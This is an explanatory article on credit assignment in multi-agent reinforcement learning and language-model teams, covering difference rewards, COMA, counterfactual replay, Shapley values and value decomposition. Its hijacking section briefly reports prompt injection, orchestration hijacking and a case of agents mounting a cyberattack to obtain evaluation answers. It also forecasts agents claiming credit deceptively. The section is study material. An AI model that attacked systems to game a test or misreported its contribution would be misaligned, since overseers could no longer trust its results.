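# Credit assignment and hijacking in multi-agent and collective systems

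## What credit assignment and hijacking mean in a collective system

A collective system is a set of interacting parts, each with some choice of its own, that people judge by a joint result. Examples include a crew of warehouse robots, a firm, a market inside a computer where programs bid for processing time, and a language-model team, in which several agents built on language models exchange messages while working on one task. Feedback in these systems is about the whole, such as an order that shipped late or a quarter that made a profit, but any improvement has to happen in the parts. Credit assignment means using that feedback to decide which parts or actions to strengthen and which to weaken.

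Hijacking is a different problem from credit assignment but has a similar cause. Because the members of a collective rely on one another, a single member, or an outsider who takes control of one, can sometimes direct the whole collective's actions or resources toward a goal its designer did not want.

### Agents, rewards and teams

Much of the exact language for credit comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each available action. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to a higher total reward over an episode, such as one whole game, become more likely. An action that reduces the immediate reward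 can therefore still be the right one.

When several learning agents share an environment, the next state and the rewards depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions at that step (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*). In most formulations the agents choose simultaneously, so none can see what the others do before choosing. If each agent has ten actions, N agents have 10^N joint actions, or a million for a team of six. As the team grows, a central controller would soon lack enough experience to learn a value for every joint action, so designers often let each agent learn its own policy. Each agent then learns while the others are also changing, and an action that led to high rewards early in training may lead to low ones later only because another agent's policy changed.

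Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the cooperative branch of the field as the one in which all agents share a single joint reward. In the standard formal model, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, each agent observes only part of the environment and acts on its own history of observations. Because the reward is shared, no agent in this model can gain at another's expense, but the agents lack information about whose actions changed the reward.

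A few terms make this exact. The global objective, written G, is the function that measures how good a joint result is for the designer. A credit rule is the formula that turns feedback on the whole into a reward for each part, and the simplest one, the team reward, hands every part the full joint reward. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, ask two things of a credit rule. It should be factored, meaning that a part raises its own reward exactly when it raises the global objective. If gᵢ is the reward of part i, and z and z′ are two joint actions that differ only in what part i does, then

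gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′).

Part i's reward should also have high learnability, meaning that it depends strongly on what part i does compared with what everyone else does. If the joint reward equals G, the team reward is trivially factored, since gᵢ and G are then the same function, but its learnability gets worse as the team grows. In a team of a hundred, the other ninety-nine parts can cause nearly all the variation in the reward that the hundredth has to learn from. Difference rewards are meant to have both properties. Each part receives the joint reward minus what the joint reward would have been if that part were absent or acting by default.

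However, the joint reward need not equal G. Designers train on a proxy reward that they can compute, and it may differ from the result they want.

### Which move, and which member

Minsky (1961) gave the classic statement of the credit assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A game of chess or checkers ends in a win or a loss, but a vast number of decisions lead to that result, and a learning machine needs a way to divide the credit among them. Minsky argued that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit for a victory works only where the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another, and that machines with such independent decisions are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

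Minsky gives an example of a comparative failure, a program by Friedberg that generated random 64-instruction programs, ran them, and after each success reinforced the individual instruction at each location. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment. An instruction achieves nothing by itself, so the credit for a working program can go only to groups of instructions that function together, such as subroutines.

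Later researchers distinguished two kinds of credit assignment. Temporal credit assignment, as Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025) use the term in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, links actions to rewards that come later. A chess player who receives +1 at the end of a won game has this problem, because the last move was not the only cause of the win. Structural credit assignment attributes an outcome to particular components, such as the instructions in Friedberg's machine or the agents in a team.

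To illustrate the structural problem, Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents gathering resources on a grid that neither can fully see. Each resource collected adds 1 to their shared reward. Agent A makes the mistake of walking away from a resource it sees, while agent B picks one up elsewhere in the same step. Because the shared reward is positive, A's learning algorithm may reinforce walking away.

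Agogino and Tumer argued that temporal and structural credit assignment are equivalent. A single agent moving through a series of states can be treated as a team, with a separate decision-maker at each state that chooses only the move out of that state. All of them choose at once, the agent follows their choices, and the rewards along its path add up to their joint result. Finding which of the agent's moves mattered then means finding which decision-maker mattered. This lets designers apply methods for one problem to the other, but it does not make real teams any easier, since those usually have both problems together. Saleh Abadi and Soh consider fully cooperative teams the hardest setting because a shared reward entangles the temporal and structural signals. Misplaced credit can slow learning and leave agents with poor policies, and in severe cases agents unlearn what they had mastered.

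The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski defines credit assignment much more broadly in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, as "the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements." The definition applies to anyone doing a task with a strategy made of interacting pieces. The pieces may be rules, people or the parts of a neural network, and the feedback may be money, a reward or an error score. By this definition, elections are partly credit assignment, and so is much of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants.

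Demski's definition makes improvement the goal, regardless of what each part deserves. By this measure, a division of the reward that everybody accepts as fair achieves nothing if each part keeps doing exactly what it did before, while a lopsided division succeeds if it leads to better work next time. The credit doesn't have to be divided at all. Demski contrasts organizations that promote and dismiss individual people with consumers who take their business from one whole company to another. The consumers don't need an opinion about who did what inside the company, but they can only keep or drop the company as a whole, so this is a slow way to find a problem in a single department, such as shipping.

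*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls identifying each agent's contribution critical for improving language-model teams, and finds that existing approaches lack a unified framework. A designer can use credit in these teams without retraining any agent, simply to decide which one to keep, replace or give more work.

### Two surveyors and a writer

Intuitions about credit can differ even in a small case. Surveyors A and B can each do a land survey alone, and writer C turns a survey into a report. The team earns 12 if C and at least one surveyor work, and otherwise it earns 0. If a, b and c are 1 for a member who works and 0 for one who stays idle, the team earns 12 × c × max(a, b). Of the eight combinations, the team earns 12 in three: A with C, B with C, and all three members together.

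Suppose all three work and the client pays the 12. Who deserves what?

An equal split gives each of them 4. C can object that the team would have earned nothing without C but could have lost either one of the surveyors and still earned 12. The surveyors can answer that C alone would have earned nothing either. And if A and B each conclude that they weren't needed and stay home tomorrow, the team earns 0. The Shapley value, which averages each member's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the members could join, gives one division, and other credit rules give others. If A, B and C are learning programs, the shares need not add up to 12, because a training reward is a signal that can be copied, and a team reward would give 12 to each.

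### What counts as hijacking

Now suppose surveyor A has a private arrangement with a neighbouring landowner. A records the boundary two metres off in the landowner's favour, C copies the figure into the report, and the client pays the 12 on delivery. This is hijacking, because the whole team's work now serves the landowner, and no one could tell from the payment.

If A had misread the instrument by the same two metres, the report would be just as wrong, but the cause would be honest error. We would ask human members about their intention, but that is a poor test for a program. A better test is whether the deviation keeps serving the same end when circumstances change. A misreading is as likely to favour the client next time, but an error arranged with the landowner is less likely to, and A may well look for another way to favour the landowner once somebody starts checking boundaries.

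Free riding does not change the team's direction. Suppose B stays at home while A does the survey and C writes it up, and B still takes a share of the 12. The client gets a sound report, though the report would suffer if A followed B's example. Unearned credit is reward that a part collects for results it did not cause. It is broader than free riding because a part can receive it without being idle. For example, the collector that walked away from a resource while its partner picked one up received unearned credit, although it was about as active as before.

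A whole team can also game its score. If the client pays by the page, A, B and C all benefit from padding the report. The proxy reward rises and the report's value falls, but no member has hijacked the others, because the fault lies in the score. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a real case in which a group of OpenAI agents coordinated a cyberattack on another company to get the answers to their own cybersecurity evaluation. Even this case is not entirely distinct from hijacking. Anderson also reports that agents cited their peers' behavior as a reason to continue, and many hijackings work through one member's influence over another.

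Hijackability, then, is how cheaply a single part or an outsider can hijack a given design. One might count the cost in members to corrupt, in messages to send or in money. The word is not a standard technical term and has no agreed unit. The established literatures have their own words, each covering some of the ground:

- *Manipulability* and *strategy-proofness* come from the theory of voting and mechanism design. A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting what it wants or knows, and manipulable if some participant can.
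- *Fault tolerance* comes from distributed computing and concerns whether a system keeps working when some components fail. Its harshest test is the Byzantine member, which may behave in any way at all, including sending different messages to different members.
- *Robustness* is looser. Maisonhaute and colleagues use it for the fact that the malfunction of one agent need not compromise the whole system.

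None of these is quite the same thing. A strategy-proof vote offers no protection if one party uses duplicate identities to control a majority of the votes (a Sybil attack), and a fault-tolerant network can still reliably deliver a harmful instruction.

Computer security uses "hijacking" in a narrower sense. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), it means an attack that changes the order in which a language-model system calls its agents, so that control passes to unsafe ones. *Architecture matters for multi agent security* (2026) is probably the closest current work to hijackability in the broad sense. Its experiments varied the roles, connections and memory of agent teams across six models. The same model on the same task could go from refusing a harmful request to complying with it when only the architecture changed. This suggests that hijackability depends at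 least as much on a system's design as on its members.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) considers hijacking by an agent that is hostile from the moment it joins, or by a benign agent that an attacker later compromises. The attacker might use prompt injection, which plants text in an agent's input that the agent then treats as an instruction. A hostile or compromised agent can do damage simply by sending arbitrary messages, ignoring tasks, or stalling.

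### From credit to control

Demski points out that when a system gives credit piece by piece, the credit a piece receives affects its ability to participate, which is how the system's strategy changes. For example, a firm promotes the people it credits with a good year, and a learning algorithm makes the credited action more frequent. If this is right, anyone who can exploit a weakness in the credit rule may be able to capture the system. Demski mentions an early economy of rules in which parasites grew rich by activating useful rules while contributing nothing. Anderson expects something similar if developers reward agents by their judged contribution to a group task, since agents would then have an incentive to free-ride, claim credit deceptively, and hide their work so that others cannot take the credit for it. This is a forecast about training methods, and the incidents Anderson describes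 do not yet bear it out.

The link between credit assignment and hijacking may not hold everywhere. An attacker who plants an instruction in A's survey notes can redirect C's report without changing anyone's reward. A team whose members no longer learn has no credit to distort, unless its designer still uses past results to decide whom to trust. Credit can also be misplaced without hijacking, as with the collector that learned to walk away from resources but served nobody's hidden purpose. The link should be strongest where a system keeps redistributing influence according to results. Even there, a more accurate credit rule might not be safer. If the team gave the most credit to whichever member looked indispensable, A would have a reason to lose B's instruments.

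## Crediting each part by what changes without it

In the late 1990s David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, working at a NASA research center, began to build a theory of reward design in which difference rewards became the main tool. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they described their task as an inverse problem. They started from the group behavior a designer wants and looked for rewards that would lead self-interested learners to produce it, whereas most sciences of collective behavior start from how individuals act and work out what the group will do.

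They thought the designer of a computer system had an easier job than a regulator. A regulator enforcing antitrust law has to add penalties to motives people already have, but the designer of a team of learning programs chooses the motives outright, and so doesn't need auctions or other devices to elicit honesty. This holds only while the designer controls every member's reward, which is no longer true once an outsider takes one over.

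### Signal and noise in a reward

A good reward in this theory is factored and has high learnability. Part i's "intelligence" at a joint action z is the share of its possible moves that would have scored no higher than the one it made, with everyone else's moves held fixed. A credit rule is factored if, at every z, each part has the same intelligence under its own reward as under the global objective G.

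If every part is at 100 percent under its own reward, none can gain by changing its move alone, which game theory calls a Nash equilibrium. With factored rewards, no single change can raise G there either, but the joint result may still not be the best possible. If surveyors A and B and writer C all stay idle, the team earns 0, and it still earns 0 if any one of them starts work alone. They need to start together, and factored rewards don't ensure that they will.

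Learnability is a ratio of signal to noise. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, compare two moves a and b that part i could make:

Λᵢ(a, b) = |E[gᵢ | a] − E[gᵢ | b]| / √(average over i's moves m of Var[gᵢ | m]).

The numerator is the average difference in the part's reward gᵢ from choosing a over b. The denominator measures how much the reward varies while the part's own move stays the same, mainly because the others keep changing theirs. The averages are taken over the records of past rounds that the part might be learning from. Given suitable scaling, a reward with higher learnability for every pair of moves produces a higher expected percentile.

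Suppose 100 agents each choose +1 or −1 at random, and G is the total. Under the team reward, an agent's own choice changes its reward by 2. The other 99 choices have a variance of 1 each, so their sum has a standard deviation of √99, or about 10, and the learnability is about 0.2. After 400 rounds, 200 with each choice, the agent's estimate of the gap between +1 and −1 would still have a standard error of about 1. This assumes that the others keep choosing at random, but they are learning too.

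### Subtracting what the others did

Now subtract from G any term D that depends only on the other parts' moves, written z₋ᵢ:

gᵢ(z) = G(z) − D(z₋ᵢ).

Every reward of this form is factored. If z and z′ differ only in what part i does, then D has the same value in both and cancels, which leaves

gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′) = G(z) − G(z′).

The part's reward therefore rises exactly when G rises, and by the same amount. Setting D to zero gives the team reward. Since any D preserves this match, the designer can pick one that cancels as much of the noise from the other parts as possible.

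The Wonderful Life utility uses the value G would have had if part i had made some fixed default move cᵢ:

WLᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

If the default is to do nothing, the subtracted term is the score of the world without that part, as in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees his town as it would be if he had never lived. For the 100 agents, with a default of 0, the others' total appears in both terms and cancels, so each agent's reward is its own +1 or −1. An agent can then find the better move by trying each one once.

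The Aristocrat utility replaces the fixed default with an average over the moves the part might have made, each weighted by its probability pᵢ(m):

AUᵢ(z) = G(z) − Σₘ pᵢ(m) G(z₋ᵢ, m).

The Aristocrat Utility measures how much better a part's actual move was than its average move. Under what Tumer and Wolpert call benign approximations, it has the highest learnability of all difference rewards. Agents that choose +1 and −1 equally often have an average move of 0, so here it gives the same reward as the Wonderful Life utility.

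The noise vanishes completely only because G is a plain sum. Suppose instead that the designer wants the total to be near zero and sets G to minus the square of the total. If the others' choices add up to R and the agent chooses x, its Wonderful Life utility with a default of 0 is −(R + x)² + R², which simplifies to −2Rx − 1. The large R² term cancels, but the reward must still depend on R, because choosing +1 helps when R is negative and hurts when R is positive. A reward that ignored the other agents therefore could not be factored here. Tumer and Wolpert state the general result that a collective usually cannot be factored and also have infinite learnability for all of its agents.

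### What the surveyors get

Take the surveying team again, with idleness as the default. All three work and the client pays 12.

- Without A, the team would still have earned 12 from B's survey, so A's difference reward is 12 − 12 = 0.
- B's is 0 for the same reason.
- Without C there would have been no report, so C's is 12 − 0 = 12.

These rewards happen to add up to 12, but they don't have to. If B stays at home while A and C work, A and C each get 12 and B gets 0, for a total of 24. When all three work, the surveyors' zeros are accurate training signals, because neither surveyor could have changed the payment alone. They cause trouble when a designer reads them as a reason to drop both surveyors.

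The size of a difference reward also depends on the default. If C's default were working rather than staying idle, C would get 0 for working and −12 for staying idle. C would still gain 12 by choosing to work, but it would no longer be true that C "earned 12". A difference reward compares the moves open to one part, so a comparison of two parts' rewards also depends on the default the designer chose for each.

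The default can also affect how well agents learn. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari simulated 100 people who each chose three of four formats for their home music systems, with G as everyone's total satisfaction. One version of the Wonderful Life utility used "chooses no format" as the default, which makes it resemble the Groves mechanism, a payment scheme from economics based on each participant's marginal contribution. Another used "chooses all formats", which nobody could do. The second default did much better, even though both rewards are factored. A default close to what the agent usually does tends to cancel more noise, and choosing three formats is closer to choosing all four than to choosing none.

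The Aristocrat utility avoids the arbitrary default, but Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert point out in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents* that it depends on the probabilities of the agent's own moves. When the agent starts learning from this reward, those probabilities change, so the reward is no longer its Aristocrat utility.

### Early experiments

Tumer and colleagues tested these rewards on agents that moved around a grid collecting tokens of different values. G was the total value collected. When each of ten agents was rewarded only for the tokens it collected itself, the group did worse than agents moving at random, because they all chased the same valuable tokens. Agents given the team reward improved, but slowly. Agents given either difference reward came close to the best possible result. With 100 agents on a larger grid, the team reward fell further behind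 the difference rewards. The researchers had to approximate the Aristocrat utility, and the approximation did no better than the simpler Wonderful Life utility.

A small example from the same work shows how the subtraction works when agents act over several steps. Two agents have two steps each, and there are two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Agent 2 can reach the 10 on its first step, and agent 1 can reach it on its second. If agent 2 were rewarded for the tokens it collects itself, it would take the 10. But agent 1 would have collected that token anyway, so the total is 10 with or without agent 2, and agent 2's Wonderful Life utility is 0. If agent 2 takes the 5 instead, the total rises to 15 and its utility is 5.

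The advantage over the team reward was large in other problems too. Wolpert and colleagues had 20 agents each choose a bin for one item, with the aim of using as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with the Wonderful Life utility used 3.3 bins on average, and agents with the team reward used 7.8. In Tumer and Wolpert's test, agents chose which of many faulty measuring devices to combine so that the errors canceled. The Aristocrat utility beat a simple search by a factor that grew with the number of devices, up to twenty with 1,000 devices. These are all toy problems in which a computer can calculate G for any joint action, including ones the agents never took.

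### COMA: estimating the counterfactual

In most real tasks nobody can compute what G would have been. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) proposed learning an estimate instead. Their method, COMA, appeared at a conference in 2018 and became the standard reference for counterfactual credit in deep reinforcement learning.

COMA belongs to the policy gradient methods, which make an action more or less probable according to a score for that action. During training, a central neural network called a critic sees the full state s and the joint action u, and estimates Q(s, u), the total reward to expect from there on. The score for agent i is its advantage:

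Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σₘ πᵢ(m | hᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, m)).

Here πᵢ(m | hᵢ) is the probability that agent i chooses action m given its observation history hᵢ. The subtracted sum, called the counterfactual baseline, holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages over agent i's possible actions, so the formula is the Aristocrat utility with the critic's estimate in place of G. The critic estimates the values of all of one agent's alternative actions in a single pass, without extra simulations or a default action.

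The Aristocrat utility's circularity does no harm in COMA. A policy gradient multiplies the score by the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. A baseline b that doesn't depend on that action contributes, on average,

Σₘ πᵢ(m) ∇log πᵢ(m) · b = b ∇Σₘ πᵢ(m) = b ∇1 = 0.

The baseline can therefore shift as the policy changes without altering the expected direction of learning. It only reduces the noise.

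Suppose C works half the time while A and B always work, and the critic is accurate. C's baseline is then 6, and its advantage is +6 for working and −6 for idling. Once C works 90 percent of the time, the baseline is 10.8 and the advantage for working is only 1.2. The advantage shrinks because C has little left to learn, although C matters to the team as much as before.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. They could not have computed difference rewards by simulation, because StarCraft can't be reset at will to replay a moment. In four scenarios, COMA won an average of 87, 81, 82 and 47 percent of games. A version with the same kind of central critic but an ordinary baseline that did not single out each agent's action won 83, 71, 76 and 39 percent. The counterfactual baseline helped in every scenario,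 though by less than one might expect from the differences in the toy problems.

In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) proved that the extra variance from learning with a joint critic grows linearly with the number of agents. COMA's baseline reduces the variance due to other agents but leaves a large variance from the agent's own exploration. They derived the baseline with the lowest possible variance, and an approximation to it improved both COMA and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), a rival method that limits how far each update can move a policy. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats COMA as the canonical example of the counterfactual approach. It adds a variant called LEICA, which averages over what teammates tend to do instead of holding their actual actions fixed, as COMA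 does.

### Replaying a transcript

Teams of language models made it possible again to run the counterfactual. Each agent's action is a whole message, so no critic can list all the alternatives as COMA's does. But if the agents communicate only through text, a designer can restore the transcript up to some point, change one message, and let the rest of the team continue. Removing the message corresponds to the Wonderful Life utility, with silence as the default. Sampling other messages the same agent might have written corresponds to the Aristocrat utility.

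Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, assign credit to an agent by removing it. Their method, CCPO, trains a pair of agents on mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. To measure the Thinker's contribution, the Solver also answers the same problem alone. The Thinker's credit is the joint reward minus the Solver's reward alone, so a Thinker that made no difference gets 0 and one that misled the Solver gets negative credit. The Solver can't be credited the same way, because without it there is no answer, so it learns from a mixture of the team's result and its own result alone.

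On MATH500, CCPO beat the team reward for all four models in the main comparison by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 of the 500 problems, but each result came from a single training run. Results elsewhere were mixed. On problems from the AMC, an American school competition, one model went from 42.5 to 52.5 percent when CCPO replaced the team reward, while another fell from 57.5 to 45. CCPO also needed extra runs and extra checking of answers, which the comparison did not adjust for. The evidence for a benefit is therefore weak, though the credit signal itself works as Li and colleagues intended.

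Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, used resampling. Their method is called C3, for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation, and works as follows:

1. Run the team and record everything each agent reads and writes.
2. Return to one agent's turn and draw several alternative messages from that same agent.
3. Insert each alternative in turn and let the later agents finish the task, one or more times.
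4. Credit each alternative with its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

Leaving an alternative out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased. If the record contains everything that affects what happens next, the only error is sampling noise. Zhang (2026) collected 84 works up to May 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and found that only C3 explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for individual messages.

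Chen and colleagues compared C3 with a learned critic, the approach COMA relies on. In a team of two, a Reasoner wrote a plan and an Actor wrote the solution. For each of 100 held-out turns, they ranked four plans by running each 16 times. C3's rankings, based on four runs per plan, had a correlation of 0.69 with these reference rankings. Two independent sets of 16 runs had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest score the reference allowed. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29, and it still fell short of C3 when given four times as much data.

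C3 also trained a better team on MATH500. With answers limited to 512 tokens (word fragments), it scored 82.8 percent over five training runs, compared with 74.5 for MAGRPO and 69.3 for MAPPO. MAGRPO gives every message in a run the same score, so it amounts to a team reward. The differences between C3 and MAGRPO on three other benchmarks were not statistically significant. The 8-point gain on MATH500 may also be partly due to the tight limit. With 2,048 tokens, the untrained model already scored 88.5, and C3 raised this only to 89.5, compared with 88.9 for MAPPO.

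### What the extra runs cost

Replay can take less computation than running the whole team each time, because it keeps everything before the altered message. For each problem, C3 drew two plans and had the Actor answer each of them four times, which takes 10 messages. The other methods ran the whole team eight times, which takes 16. In the setting with longer answers, C3 used 120 million training tokens and MAPPO used 192 million.

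The saving shrinks for early messages in a long chain, because most of the team comes after them. Crediting every message in a chain of ten agents, with four alternatives for each message and four continuations per alternative, would take 760 new messages if no runs were shared, compared with 10 for the original run.

The more serious difficulty is that early messages may make little difference. Chen and colleagues derived the noise in one credit estimate as σ²n²/(B(n − 1)), where n is the number of alternatives, B is the total number of continuations at that turn, and σ² is how much the final reward varies after a given message. The formula does not include the number of agents, and it fit the measured noise in teams with 2 to 10 turns. But in longer chains, the opening alternatives differed less in their effect on the reward. When the researchers split the continuations in half and ranked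 these alternatives separately in each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.64 in the two-agent chain and at 0.01 in the ten-agent chain. The first of the ten agents only restated the problem, and its wording hardly affected the reward. On their figures, ranking its messages as reliably as those in the two-agent chain would take on the order of a hundred continuations per alternative in each half, instead of the two they used. A designer would do better to use those runs on other agents.

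### When later agents read an altered transcript

Removing a message takes away its content and also leaves a gap in the transcript that later agents read. They may never see such a gap in a normal run, and may behave differently because of it. Chen and colleagues proved that if a later agent reads the message word for word, and the earlier agent would never have sent a blank one, then none of the inputs the later agent could receive after the removal could occur in a normal run. More runs cannot fix this, because they only measure the wrong situation more precisely. C3 avoids the problem by inserting only messages that the agent could have written.

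They also measured the effect in a team of three by deleting the first agent's message on 150 problems. In the 52 cases where that message had the most influence and its alternatives led to different results, deleting it moved the estimated credit up or down by an average of 0.20, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. Some of that must be sampling noise. The increases and decreases nearly canceled, with a mean change of +0.02. Using a fixed placeholder instead of an empty message made no detectable difference.

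Li and colleagues, however, proved that removing an agent introduces no bias into its training. Both results are correct because they concern different quantities. Deletion shifts the credit of every message the agent might have written at that turn by the same amount, just as changing C's default from idle to working lowered C's reward by 12 whatever C did. This constant drops out of the expected policy gradient, as COMA's baseline does. But it remains when a designer compares one agent's credit with another's, for instance to decide which to replace. The proof also covers only an idealized version of CCPO, and the actual training rescales the rewards in ways the proof leaves out.

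Removal is still the better test for some decisions, such as whether to drop the Thinker. A designer making that choice needs to know how the Solver does alone, which can't be learned by resampling the Thinker's messages. If the Thinker makes the same mistake every time, all its alternatives score equally badly and C3 gives each a credit of 0, whereas removal would reveal the harm.

Both kinds of replay require a team that can be returned to an earlier state. Chen and colleagues' workflows are designed to allow this, because each agent reads only the problem, fixed instructions and earlier messages. If a system also used tool results, stored memories or decisions about who acts next, these would have to be recorded too, or generated again in each run. If an agent has already sent an email or changed a shared database, restoring the text does not undo this, and the replayed result may be wrong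 by an unknown amount. Chen and colleagues recommend assuming that a system has such hidden state unless someone can show that it doesn't.

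## Dividing one reward among all the parts

Difference rewards can add up to more than the joint result, as they did in the surveying team when B stayed at home. This is harmless in training, but a client who has 12 to pay the team can't pay its members 24, and a manager who wants to know how much each member contributed to the 12 needs contributions that add up to 12. Another family of credit rules therefore starts by requiring the shares to add up to the joint result.

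### Averaging over every order of arrival

The best known of these rules is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine the members arriving one at a time, each receiving whatever its arrival adds to the result. What a member adds depends on who is already there, so Shapley averaged over all the possible orders. Let v(S) be the result that a group S, called a coalition, would achieve without the others. In a team N with n members, the share of member i is

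φᵢ = Σ over all S not containing i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The factor with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For the surveyors A and B and the writer C, there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
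| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- *Efficiency:* the shares add up to v(N), the result of the whole team.
- *Symmetry:* two members who would add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- *Null member:* a member who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
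- *Additivity:* if the team does two jobs, a member's share of the combined result is the sum of its shares in each.

For the surveying team, the axioms force a single answer. Let a, b and c each equal 1 if that member works and 0 otherwise. The payment 12 × c × max(a, b) then equals 12ac + 12bc − 12abc. Additivity allows each term to be divided separately and the shares added. B doesn't affect 12ac, so A and C get 6 each from it, and B and C likewise get 6 each from 12bc. The deduction of 12abc applies only when all three work, so each bears 4 of it. A and B therefore get 6 − 4 = 2 each, and C gets 6 + 6 − 4 = 8.

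### A fair share can be a poor incentive

Unlike difference rewards, the Shapley value isn't factored, which is a defect in a training reward. Suppose that each surveyor who works costs the team 1 in travel, and that B and C are already working. The team earns 11. If A also works, the team earns 10, because the second survey adds a cost and no revenue. But A's Shapley share rises from 0 to 1, which is its share of 2 from the earlier example minus its travel cost. If A were trained on this reward, it would learn to work even though that makes the team worse off.

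Dividing blame raises a similar problem. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) divided the gap between the best result a team could have achieved and its actual result. In the Shapley version, a coalition's value is the improvement its members could make by changing their own behavior while everyone else behaved as before.

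Suppose agent 1 can either work alone, which earns 1, or wait for agent 2. Waiting earns 10 if agent 2 comes and 0 if it doesn't, and agent 2 never comes. If agent 1 waits, the gap between the actual and best possible results is 10. Agent 1 alone could have improved the result by 1, agent 2 alone by 10, and both together by 10, so the Shapley formula gives agent 1 a blame of 0.5 and agent 2 a blame of 9.5. If agent 1 works alone, the gap shrinks to 9. Now neither agent could improve the result without the other, so each gets a blame of 4.5. Agent 1 therefore gets nine times as much blame for working alone as for waiting, even though working alone is the better choice when agent 2 never comes.

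Triantafyllou and colleagues observed the same effect in a simulated grid where one agent could override another's moves. The overriding agent's Shapley blame was not lowest when it acted on a correct model of its partner. They also proved that no rule can avoid this problem if it also assigns the whole gap, treats equal members equally and assigns no blame to members who contributed nothing to the gap. Their own rule leaves some of the gap unassigned so that it can provide a weaker guarantee that better performance won't bring more blame.

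### The cost of counting coalitions

A team of three has eight coalitions, counting the empty one. A team of ten has 1,024, and a team of twenty has just over a million. In a language-model team, finding v(S) means running the task with only the members of S, probably several times, because the output varies between runs.

To reduce computation, the designer can draw some orders at random, add the members one by one in each order, and average what each member added. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) uses this method to explain the behavior of trained agents. C adds either 12 or 0 in each sampled order, with a standard deviation of about 5.7, so an estimate from 100 orders would typically be off by about 0.6. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. The sampled shares still sum to exactly v(N), provided each coalition's value stays fixed, because the members' additions in each order total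 v(N).

Sampling isn't worthwhile for small teams. With ten members, sampling 100 orders can take up to 1,000 runs, nearly as many as the exact calculation. With twenty members, it takes at most 2,000 runs, compared with about a million for the exact calculation.

### Learning the split

Deep reinforcement learning took a different approach to division, in which the agents' values are fitted to the joint reward during training. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, assumed that the value of a joint action is roughly a sum of individual values:

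Q(joint action) ≈ Q₁(action of agent 1) + … + Qₙ(action of agent n).

Each Qᵢ is a neural network that receives only its own agent's observations. During training, the algorithm compares the sum with the joint reward and passes the error back through the sum to every network, so no agent needs a reward of its own. After training, the agents can act separately, because each agent choosing its own highest-valued action produces the joint action with the highest sum.

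This method, known as VDN, was developed partly to address the "lazy agent" problem. In a soccer team that learns from goals alone, shots by the weaker player usually turn out worse, so that player learns to stop shooting.

VDN's individual values add up to the estimated team value, but they aren't shares of credit. Adding 5 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 5 from all of another's leaves every sum and choice unchanged, so only the differences between an agent's own actions are meaningful. If the surveying team tried all eight combinations of working and idling equally often, the best additive fit would make working worth 9 more than idling for C and 3 more for each surveyor. These differences are each member's average contribution over all coalitions, weighted equally, which game theorists call the Banzhaf index. They total 15 instead of 12, but all three members correctly choose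 to work.

*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the sum with a more flexible function. A mixing network combines the individual values, and its weights can't be negative, so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. This condition, called monotonicity, ensures that the agents' separate best choices form the best joint choice under the fitted values. Other networks set the mixing weights from the full state of the environment, which is needed only during training.

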